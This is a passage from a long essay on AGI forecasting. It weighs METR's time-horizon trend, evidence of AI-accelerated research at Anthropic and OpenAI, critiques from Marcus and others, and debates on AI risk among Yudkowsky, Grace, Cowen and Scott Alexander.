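where β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. For an 80% horizon, METR finds the shorter t at which p is 0.8.

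The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks close to its horizon, between 90 minutes and three hours long. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

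METR (2026) re-estimated many of the horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. The table adds two later models. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
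| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | 16 hours or more | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current figures for the earlier models differ somewhat from these. The growth is far larger than any such correction. GPT-4 could do tasks that take a programmer a few minutes, and three years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a day or more.

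The measured speed of that growth depends on the starting year. Over the whole series since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a similar figure, about seven months. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Since 2024 it has doubled every 89 days, though METR gave no interval for that figure.

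The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. The measurements are least certain for long tasks. People had done and timed only five of the 31 tasks that METR expected to take a person eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the others. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, stressed that the measurement for Opus 4.6 was "extremely noisy".

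Successive doublings may also represent unequal amounts of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 probably came from models crossing this easier range. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, and between that model and Claude Opus 4.5 the horizon still doubled about every 113 days.

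When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly all of the tasks, they can't be used to measure its upper limit. METR responded on 20 November with a new round of measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement.

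### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is 167 hours, or a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Going from 12 hours to 167 is a factor of 13.9, which is 3.8 doublings, because 2 to the power of 3.8 is about 13.9. If D is the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 × D

If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a model would reach a horizon of one month in January 2027, 338 days after the middle of February 2026. If it doubles every four months, the date is May 2027, and if it doubles every 196 days, the date is the end of February 2028. The fastest and slowest of these doubling times are both METR's own, and they give dates about thirteen months apart.

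The starting point matters about as much as the speed of doubling. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, which left 5.1 doublings to go at the low end and 1.3 at the high end.

| Doubling time | Date if the horizon was 66 hours | Date if it was 12 hours | Date if it was 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | June 2026 | January 2027 | May 2027 |
| 4 months | July 2026 | May 2027 | October 2027 |
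| 196 days | November 2026 | End of February 2028 | November 2028 |

The dates range from June 2026 to November 2028, so the chart is not precise enough to predict a particular month, but all of them are well within five years. In 2025, METR's researchers extrapolated from the slower trend and expected AI to manage many month-long software tasks by 2030. Anyone who thinks even November 2028 is too early would have to argue that the trend will slow to below its average rate since 2019, or that the tasks measure the wrong thing.

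### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending the straight line may underestimate future progress if AI systems help to build their successors. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining whether this was happening at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with access to internal data and staff. It reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

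METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train the models, did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI. If that is right, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

METR stressed that its estimate was very uncertain, and put the plausible range for the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole would speed up less than the tasks its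 employees hand over to AI. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's work, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR took no payment for the work. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and evidence of rapid progress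 can help a company do that.

The acceleration has other possible explanations. The technology writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because money also buys staff, data and experiments, but it makes the 80 per cent look less secure.

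OpenAI has released more of its data. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

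OpenAI warned that some of this gain may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The results also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who handled the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, their colleagues said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams for later training and safety monitoring still credited people with everything.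 The shift is small, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

METR has also tested whether agents can improve a real piece of AI research at a reasonable cost. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further one per cent improvement took people about $2,500 worth of labour. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per run to reduce the time further. The best agents beat people on cost only with budgets up to about $3,300. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 managed real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced none that survived checking, so this test also shows the models improving.

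For AI-assisted research to turn into recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI must speed up research by more than the next improvement grows harder to find. Suppose the first generation takes a year to build. If each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each improvement takes 1.2 times as much research as the last, the second generation takes 1.2/1.5 of a year, or 9.6 months, and the third takes 7.7. If we swap the two numbers, AI still speeds up research, but each generation takes longer than the last, with the second taking 15 months and the third nearly 19.

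METR's findings suggest that Anthropic was accelerating over the past year, partly because its inputs grew, but they can't establish how much harder the next improvements will be. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and said it had no confidence in this conclusion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) names two possible bottlenecks, the supply of compute and the tasks that resist automation, which take up a growing share of researchers' time as agents do the rest.

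The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the strongest reading of METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that a "naive" extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he reports that several forecasters shortened their timelines after the report, and he thinks some went too far. He puts the chance that an AI system will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. McCandlish, who knows what Anthropic redacted, says that it is hard to tell how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and that METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

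### From half the tasks to reliable work

Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and many people became alarmed. He praises the model's coding but calls a 50 per cent success rate a low bar. His main complaint about current AI has always been that it is unreliable, and a chart of tasks that models complete half the time doesn't address that.

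We can estimate how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. In 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's early results fit a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could be trusted at the 99% level only with tasks of up to about ten minutes.

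The model slightly overestimates the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which was about four hours against a 50% horizon of at least 16. But it gives an estimate of how much Marcus's objection matters if the trend continues. A factor of seventy is about six more doublings, or two years at four months each. Requiring 99% reliability would therefore delay month-long tasks from 2027 to 2029, provided that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one.

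METR expects that it will, because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. It has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require a great many very short tasks. OpenAI's data are less encouraging. When we fit METR's kind of curve to the four success rates above, we find that the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16, so although the agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, the tasks they could be trusted to complete were hardly any longer.

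This is a rough calculation from two points in each month, and the 80 per cent figures are extrapolated far outside the range of task lengths in the data. Naam, who had the full series, also gets 16 minutes for October after adjusting for vague or impossible requests, and finds that the figure grew slowly. If the pattern lasts, Marcus's objection points to a problem much more serious than a two-year delay.

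How much reliability matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. If tests can show whether a program works, a company can run an agent several times and keep a version that passes. This doesn't help when checking takes as long as doing the work, or with tasks that an agent fails every time, which made up a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the same arithmetic to argue against language models in general. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, and he argues that if each piece carries a small risk of a mistake that takes the answer off course, the chance of a good answer shrinks exponentially with length. This would be decisive if the risk were fixed and the model could never recover from a mistake. METR's series is good evidence that at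 least one of those conditions is false, because models can now finish tasks hundreds of times longer than they could in 2023. Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to conventional tools around the model, such as programs that run and verify its code. He takes this as support for his long-held view that AI needs both neural networks and conventional software. He may be right, but which part of the system deserves the credit matters little for forecasting what AI will do.

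### From software to all cognitive work

A chart of software tasks can show that AGI is near only if progress in software carries over to other work. METR doesn't claim that it does, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends from very different starting points, though the data were less robust. This is the best support for extrapolating beyond software, because an area that starts 30 times lower but grows at the same rate will reach the same level about five doublings later.

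METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, even in software. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes through the differences that METR's own researchers list: a computer scores the result, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample. METR says most of its testers went to one of the world's top hundred universities, and that its testers average about five years of experience. Mistakes in those times could make every horizon too long or too short, but they would not by themselves make the horizons grow. The tidiness is a bigger problem, because METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it.

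Naam compares the 80% horizons that people extrapolate from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google report from their own work. The extrapolated figure is 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 41 times Google's 9 minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, overestimated the companies' figures by a factor of more than a hundred. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a capable newcomer to the project, and a specialist who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained at OpenAI.

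If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would mean a delay of five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam thinks the gap is growing, and OpenAI's figures support him at the 80 per cent level. His data come from AI research, the work through which AI is supposed to speed up its own progress, so slow growth there weakens the case for self-improvement as well as for AGI.

Other tests of real work in November gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from her employer, the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to grade. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people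 at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results have improved within a year, so they don't show a fixed limit. METR rated the designs of the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The same article attributes the difference between software and judgement partly to training. Developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many times and its successes shape its later behaviour. This works best when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, and it is hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction. Judgement may still improve, but a trend in coding is poor evidence of how fast it will.

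METR's tasks test some of the missing abilities on Demis Hassabis's list better than others. Reasoning that collapses into basic errors should cause failed tasks, so growth in the horizon is some evidence that this problem is shrinking. The tasks are a weaker test of continuous learning and reliable memory, because METR designs them to require no prior knowledge of a project and compares the agent with a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee with two years in the job is worth more than a new hire mainly because of what she has learned there. METR's chart could therefore keep rising even if models never learned from experience in this way.

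LeCun's deeper objection is also of this kind. He thinks human-level intelligence needs an internal model of how the world behaves, learned largely from watching it, and that text alone won't provide one. Software tasks can't settle this because they consist almost entirely of text. Marcus asks whether Mythos could watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss the plot sensibly, which is a fair and easy test. Failure in the physical world matters a great deal under the definition of AGI Hassabis gave at Davos, which includes an athlete's skill, but hardly at all if AGI means the ability to do most paid work at a computer.

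### From the past rate to the future rate

In his 2017 essay, Brooks gives an example of an exponential trend that stopped. In 2002, about $400 bought an iPod with 10 gigabytes of storage. The same money bought 20 gigabytes in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Extending that trend to 2017 gives 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256 and cost much more than $400. Brooks explains that exponential trends end when they reach a physical limit, or when nobody has an economic reason to continue them.

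It is a good warning, because a shopper in 2007 could have looked at the five figures and found no hint of slowing. METR is in the same position. It sees no sign of levelling off yet, so it rejects a logistic curve, the S-shape that levels off. It adds that small differences in the data could produce wildly different ceilings for anyone who fitted such a curve to only the early part. We therefore can't work out from the measurements where the ceiling is.

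But Brooks extrapolated a long way. The iPod's storage had doubled four times, and his line to 2017 required ten more doublings. METR's horizon doubled nearly eight times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and needs fewer than four more doublings to reach a working month. The iPod example is therefore stronger evidence against predictions of systems that do a century of work than against predictions of month-long software tasks. iPod storage stopped growing because people had as much room for music as they wanted, but this economic reason for stopping looks weak for AI so far. The typical OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September.

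Costs could still slow the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, extrapolates from the faster growth to a median estimate of about three years until AGI, but also forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because of the cost of reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training a model, developers could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Once it accounts for a large share, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost. Ord, who has made much the same argument at greater length, thinks that reinforcement learning is expensive for the gains it delivers, and that the cheap gains have mostly been made already.

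AI self-improvement also depends on chips. Automated researchers can think of more experiments, but someone still has to pay for the chips to run them, and an idea that only works at full scale has to be tested in a full-scale training run. AI might find ways to get more from the same chips, as the speedrun volunteers did when they made training more than twenty times faster on standard hardware. The agents METR set to the same contest have so far added one or two per cent.

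## The case for concern without knowing the date

Someone can doubt every date that METR's chart suggests and still worry about AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this kind of worry in a 2017 essay, before anyone had a series of time horizons to extend. He claimed that there is no fire alarm for AGI, meaning that nothing short of AGI itself will make everyone agree that it is close. He concluded that people who want a clear sign before they start work on safety will start too late.

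### Smoke in the room

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. A student alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look frightened, so each student stays outwardly calm while checking the others, who also look calm.

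Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to act on fear of a fire. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, and he could not remember one alarm in his life that had meant a real fire. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks silly for walking out. He thought that signs of AGI would always be more like smoke, because someone could explain them away. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed.

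This prediction has held up fairly well. Greg Brockman thinks AGI is here or about one model away, while Gary Marcus, watching the same systems, expects none this decade. But Yudkowsky also predicted that people would not feel free to say "AGI is ten years off" until AGI was very near and the signs were blatant. Company heads now openly say it is five years away or less, so either AGI is very near or he was wrong about that.

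He answered people who thought AGI was too distant to work on with Stuart Russell's example of approaching aliens, which a reader later put to Narayanan and Kapoor. If our telescopes showed a spaceship that would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today, and anyone who preferred to wait should have to say what work to begin and when. The example assumes that the ship is coming, so Milton Mueller, who thinks AGI is an illusion, can ignore it. It is still a good answer to the more common view that AGI will come eventually but nobody needs to work on it yet.

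### What experts could not see coming

Yudkowsky's evidence that experts miss what is coming is mostly from aviation and physics. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he supervised the first reactor to sustain one. Yudkowsky argues that an inventor who can't see how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two, and that people outside the leading team see even less. He does not claim that a forecast of fifty years is always wrong.

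These two striking cases show that even the best-informed person in the world can confidently say "not soon" when a technology is very close. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and many technologies really were decades away when experts said so. Yudkowsky argues that to do better, a forecaster would have to understand AGI well enough to know what is missing, and that nobody is likely to understand it that well until it is almost built. He accepts that this also rules out a confident "soon", and he suspects that the best forecasters say "could be tomorrow, could be decades" until AGI arrives. METR's chart is a partial answer to his argument, because a forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what is missing.

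Yudkowsky also tested the sceptics' confidence at a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was a robot that could put away the contents of a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. (If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, which of them is too big?) The best systems were then scoring between 50 and 60 per cent. A few months later one reached about 70, which didn't refute the prediction but did narrow the gap.

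The silence impressed Yudkowsky because two years should be easier to forecast than ten, so people who could rule out AGI for decades ought to have been ready to name some things AI could not do in the shorter term.

The challenge is harder than it sounds, however, because naming the "least impressive" impossible feat requires knowing exactly where the boundary of the possible lies. A doctor can be sure that a seventy-year-old patient won't run a marathon in two and a half hours, even if she can't name the slowest time that is out of his reach. The panellists were likewise right to rule out AGI by 2019, despite their silence. Their silence gives more reason to doubt forecasts of thirty or fifty years, which depend on some view of how the boundary will move.

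Yudkowsky's other evidence is a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance of this happening within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could take over every occupation, and they gave an even chance within 121 years. The two questions are nearly the same, but the answers are 77 years apart. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire, since the second group had first estimated dates for several particular occupations. Even so, forecasts that shift by decades when the question is reworded are too unstable to plan around.

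### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who ran that survey with others, agrees "forcefully" with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with its account of fire alarms (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stay in their seats even though an alarm is also ringing. In another filmed test, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do. Grace suspects that real alarms help mainly by waking people, putting some authority behind the order to leave, and making an unbearable noise.

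Grace also thinks people seldom need an alarm to act. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, and national bans followed, but presumably a smaller group had worried and investigated first. A few scientists became uneasy about some recombinant DNA experiments. Others resisted these scientists until the end, but the concern grew, and researchers met at Asilomar to discuss it. Even Hiroshima may not have been a clear signal, since Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. Grace adds that surrender may be a poor analogy for leaving a burning building.

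In her experience, people usually escalate. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this down but rarely stops it.

Grace is not sure that the groups in the experiment behaved badly, since the smoke was harmless. Students who stayed put said afterwards that they had taken it for steam or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. When the evidence is unclear, someone sitting with two unworried people has some reason to be less worried than someone sitting alone.

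Yudkowsky and Grace give fairly different practical advice. Yudkowsky wants his readers to act now because he thinks they will never get a better sign. Grace points out that this doesn't follow, since the absence of an alarm is not evidence of a fire. She tells people to keep judging the evidence, correct for their own fear of looking foolish, and build alarms if they think alarms matter. They could choose measurable benchmarks well in advance and get authoritative agreement on what to do when AI reaches them. METR's time horizon is roughly this kind of measurement, but it becomes an alarm only if people have already agreed what to do when it reaches a particular number of hours.

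Grace seems to be right about how societies come to take risks seriously. But gradual escalation only protects people from dangers that develop more slowly, and in most countries the covid pandemic developed faster. In a footnote, Grace says she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects the coordinated moment to act will come too late. So she and Yudkowsky are closer in their views on AI itself than their argument about alarms suggests.

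### A certain danger with no date

Yudkowsky has since become more certain about the danger but no more certain about the date. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about machines smarter than people, which means ASI rather than AGI. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an answer on the book's website, separates easy predictions from hard ones. Leo Szilard, the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions, warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have known that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares put the arrival date of dangerous AI among the hard predictions and say that nobody knows it.

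Those who make this case cite forecasts that went wrong. In 2021 forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they said 2037, and a year after that 2033. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did it in July 2025. Each of these surprises made progress look faster than forecasters had expected, but it would be a mistake to subtract a few years from the current forecast for that reason, because forecasters learn. In July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed October 2032 for its "first general AI system". If that is the same question, the date has moved by about a year at most since 2023.

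Wilbur Wright's forecast appears here too, but as a thousand years until flight instead of fifty. The difference hardly matters to the argument, but this forecast, the most famous failed one in the debate, was a dejected remark to his brother. The same page has a better-documented example. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years, about two months before the Wrights flew.

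Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, but they also write that "we know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous". These claims are consistent. A doctor can know that a disease is fatal without knowing which year the patient will die, and Szilard could be confident about the energy in a chain reaction without knowing when anyone would build a bomb.

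But by the time Szilard wrote, experiments had shown that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If researchers understand AI too poorly to say what it lacks, it is fair to ask how anyone can be certain what it will do once it is finished. Yudkowsky and Soares need to argue that nearly every such machine would be deadly, whatever its design, so that the details they don't know make no difference. Uncertainty about the date neither contradicts nor supports that argument.

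Most people who are concerned about AGI without claiming to know the date don't rely on it being imminent. They only have to think that a catastrophe is likely enough to be worth some effort now. Toby Ord, for example, argues for planning across a broad range of dates.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen thinks that nobody knows what AI will do, and that we should go ahead with it. He gave his reasons in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. For most of living memory, he writes, Americans have been physically safe and have seen no truly radical technological change. He says AI will bring such change, and that people who have never lived through "moving" history don't know how to react.

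Nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would do. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, and it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody foresaw the final effects of fire or fossil fuels either. Someone assessing fire in advance would have correctly pointed out that it burns things and kills people. Cowen would still take fire and the printing press, and he thinks any sensible person would. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely.

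His most interesting argument is about how people talk themselves into fear. Destroying is easier than creating, so destruction is also easier to describe. A story in which AI kills everyone can be very short, but one in which millions of people adapt, found companies, change laws and muddle through is hard to tell, because nobody can see how the parts will fit together. The longer someone thinks about the future, therefore, the more pessimistic they will become, whether or not the future is actually bad.

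Cowen acknowledges the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the old stability is ending anyway and we can only choose whether the upheaval comes with the benefits of AI. He adds that AI might help with other existential risks, and that China might build it first if America waited. He sees no prospect of international cooperation. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

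Some of Cowen's claims are hard to reconcile with agnosticism. He says that nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of such a technology, but also that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and that AI may extend American hegemony "just a bit more". A consistent agnostic would have to give up optimistic forecasts as well as pessimistic ones. His historical examples are also less reassuring than they look, because we can only look back on technologies that didn't kill everyone. The record would contain no human extinction even if we had survived only by luck.

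The point about stories is better, and it is a reason to discount an argument for doom that grows more convincing with every retelling. But "it will probably be fine" is as short as "boom", and people can be just as lazy in believing it. A story that is easy to tell can also be true. Engineers are sometimes right that a bad reactor design would melt down, even though a meltdown is much easier to describe than everything a city will do with the electricity.

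Two months later, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) took a more defensible position. He said that people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give up freedom over a risk that is far from certain. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying that he has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world. He has looked at the arguments and found them weak, which is a respectable position but different from saying that nobody can know.

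### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen's post in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He described the fallacy as concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He thought people had made the same mistake about dates by treating "nobody knows when AGI will come" as "not soon". Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 per cent, so he expected that things would probably turn out well, but he objected to inferring this from uncertainty.

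He had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument and tried three.

Cowen may be relying on a base rate. Hardly anything has ever threatened to kill all of humanity, so we should expect AI not to, unless someone gives us strong evidence that it will. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. No such ship has ever come, so there is no base rate for whether one would kill us. We could instead compare AI to past inventions. There have been perhaps a hundred major ones since agriculture, and none of them wiped us out, which suggests a risk of about zero. Or we could compare it to the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one in our own ancestry, as when *Homo habilis* succeeded australopithecus. Alexander says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a risk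 of about 100 per cent.

Laplace's rule of succession, a more cautious way of counting that avoids forecasts of exactly zero or one, still gives very different estimates for the two lists. It puts the chance of an event that has happened k times in n trials at (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/102, or about 1 per cent, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93 per cent, for the species. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is entirely about which list AI belongs on.

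Bloggers on the rationalist site LessWrong call this "reference class tennis", and Alexander repeats their advice not to play. That advice goes too far, because some comparisons are better than others. His list of species is a poor match for AI in at least two ways. Nobody built *Homo erectus*, and an ancestral species can disappear by evolving into the next one, without being killed off. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten disputes the wider claim that cleverer species always dominate, pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but would find it hard to get rid of the mice around them. The list of inventions is also seriously flawed, because ploughs and steam engines don't make plans. Such criticism can show that a base rate deserves little weight, but it can't produce a good one when the event in question has never happened, which is also why Narayanan and Kapoor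 distrust such estimates.

Cowen might instead mean that the future could go in perhaps a hundred ways, and that extinction, as only one of them, has a chance of about 1 per cent. His remark that all the possibilities are distant fits this reading. Alexander suggests that the aliens might be scientists or missionaries, might need to buy uranium for the trip home, or might be long dead. Anyone could invent a hundred more harmless stories and halve the estimated risk without learning anything about the ship. The calculation wrongly treats the stories as equally likely and equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" covers thousands of detailed stories, while "the aliens must give gingerbread to one civilisation every 555 galactic years" covers very few.

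The last version is that we should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander answers with the early weeks of covid, when officials said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had done the study, so there was no evidence either way.

Alexander's objections to all three positions succeed, though it isn't clear that Cowen holds any of them. Alexander quotes but doesn't answer the argument that stories are easy to tell, which isn't a base rate, a count of scenarios or a demand for proof. He also doesn't answer the claim that there is no stable world to stay in, which is more about what to do than how likely disaster is. His best question is whether Cowen means 33, 5 or 1 per cent when he calls extinction a "distant possibility". The phrase is vague enough that a writer can use it to admit the risk while dismissing it.

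### Fifty per cent

Near the end of his reply, Alexander proposes his own rule, that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50 per cent. His example is the meaningless question "are bloxors greeblic?", where nobody can have a reason to prefer yes to no. Anyone who gives another number, he says, is relying on something besides uncertainty and should explain what it is.

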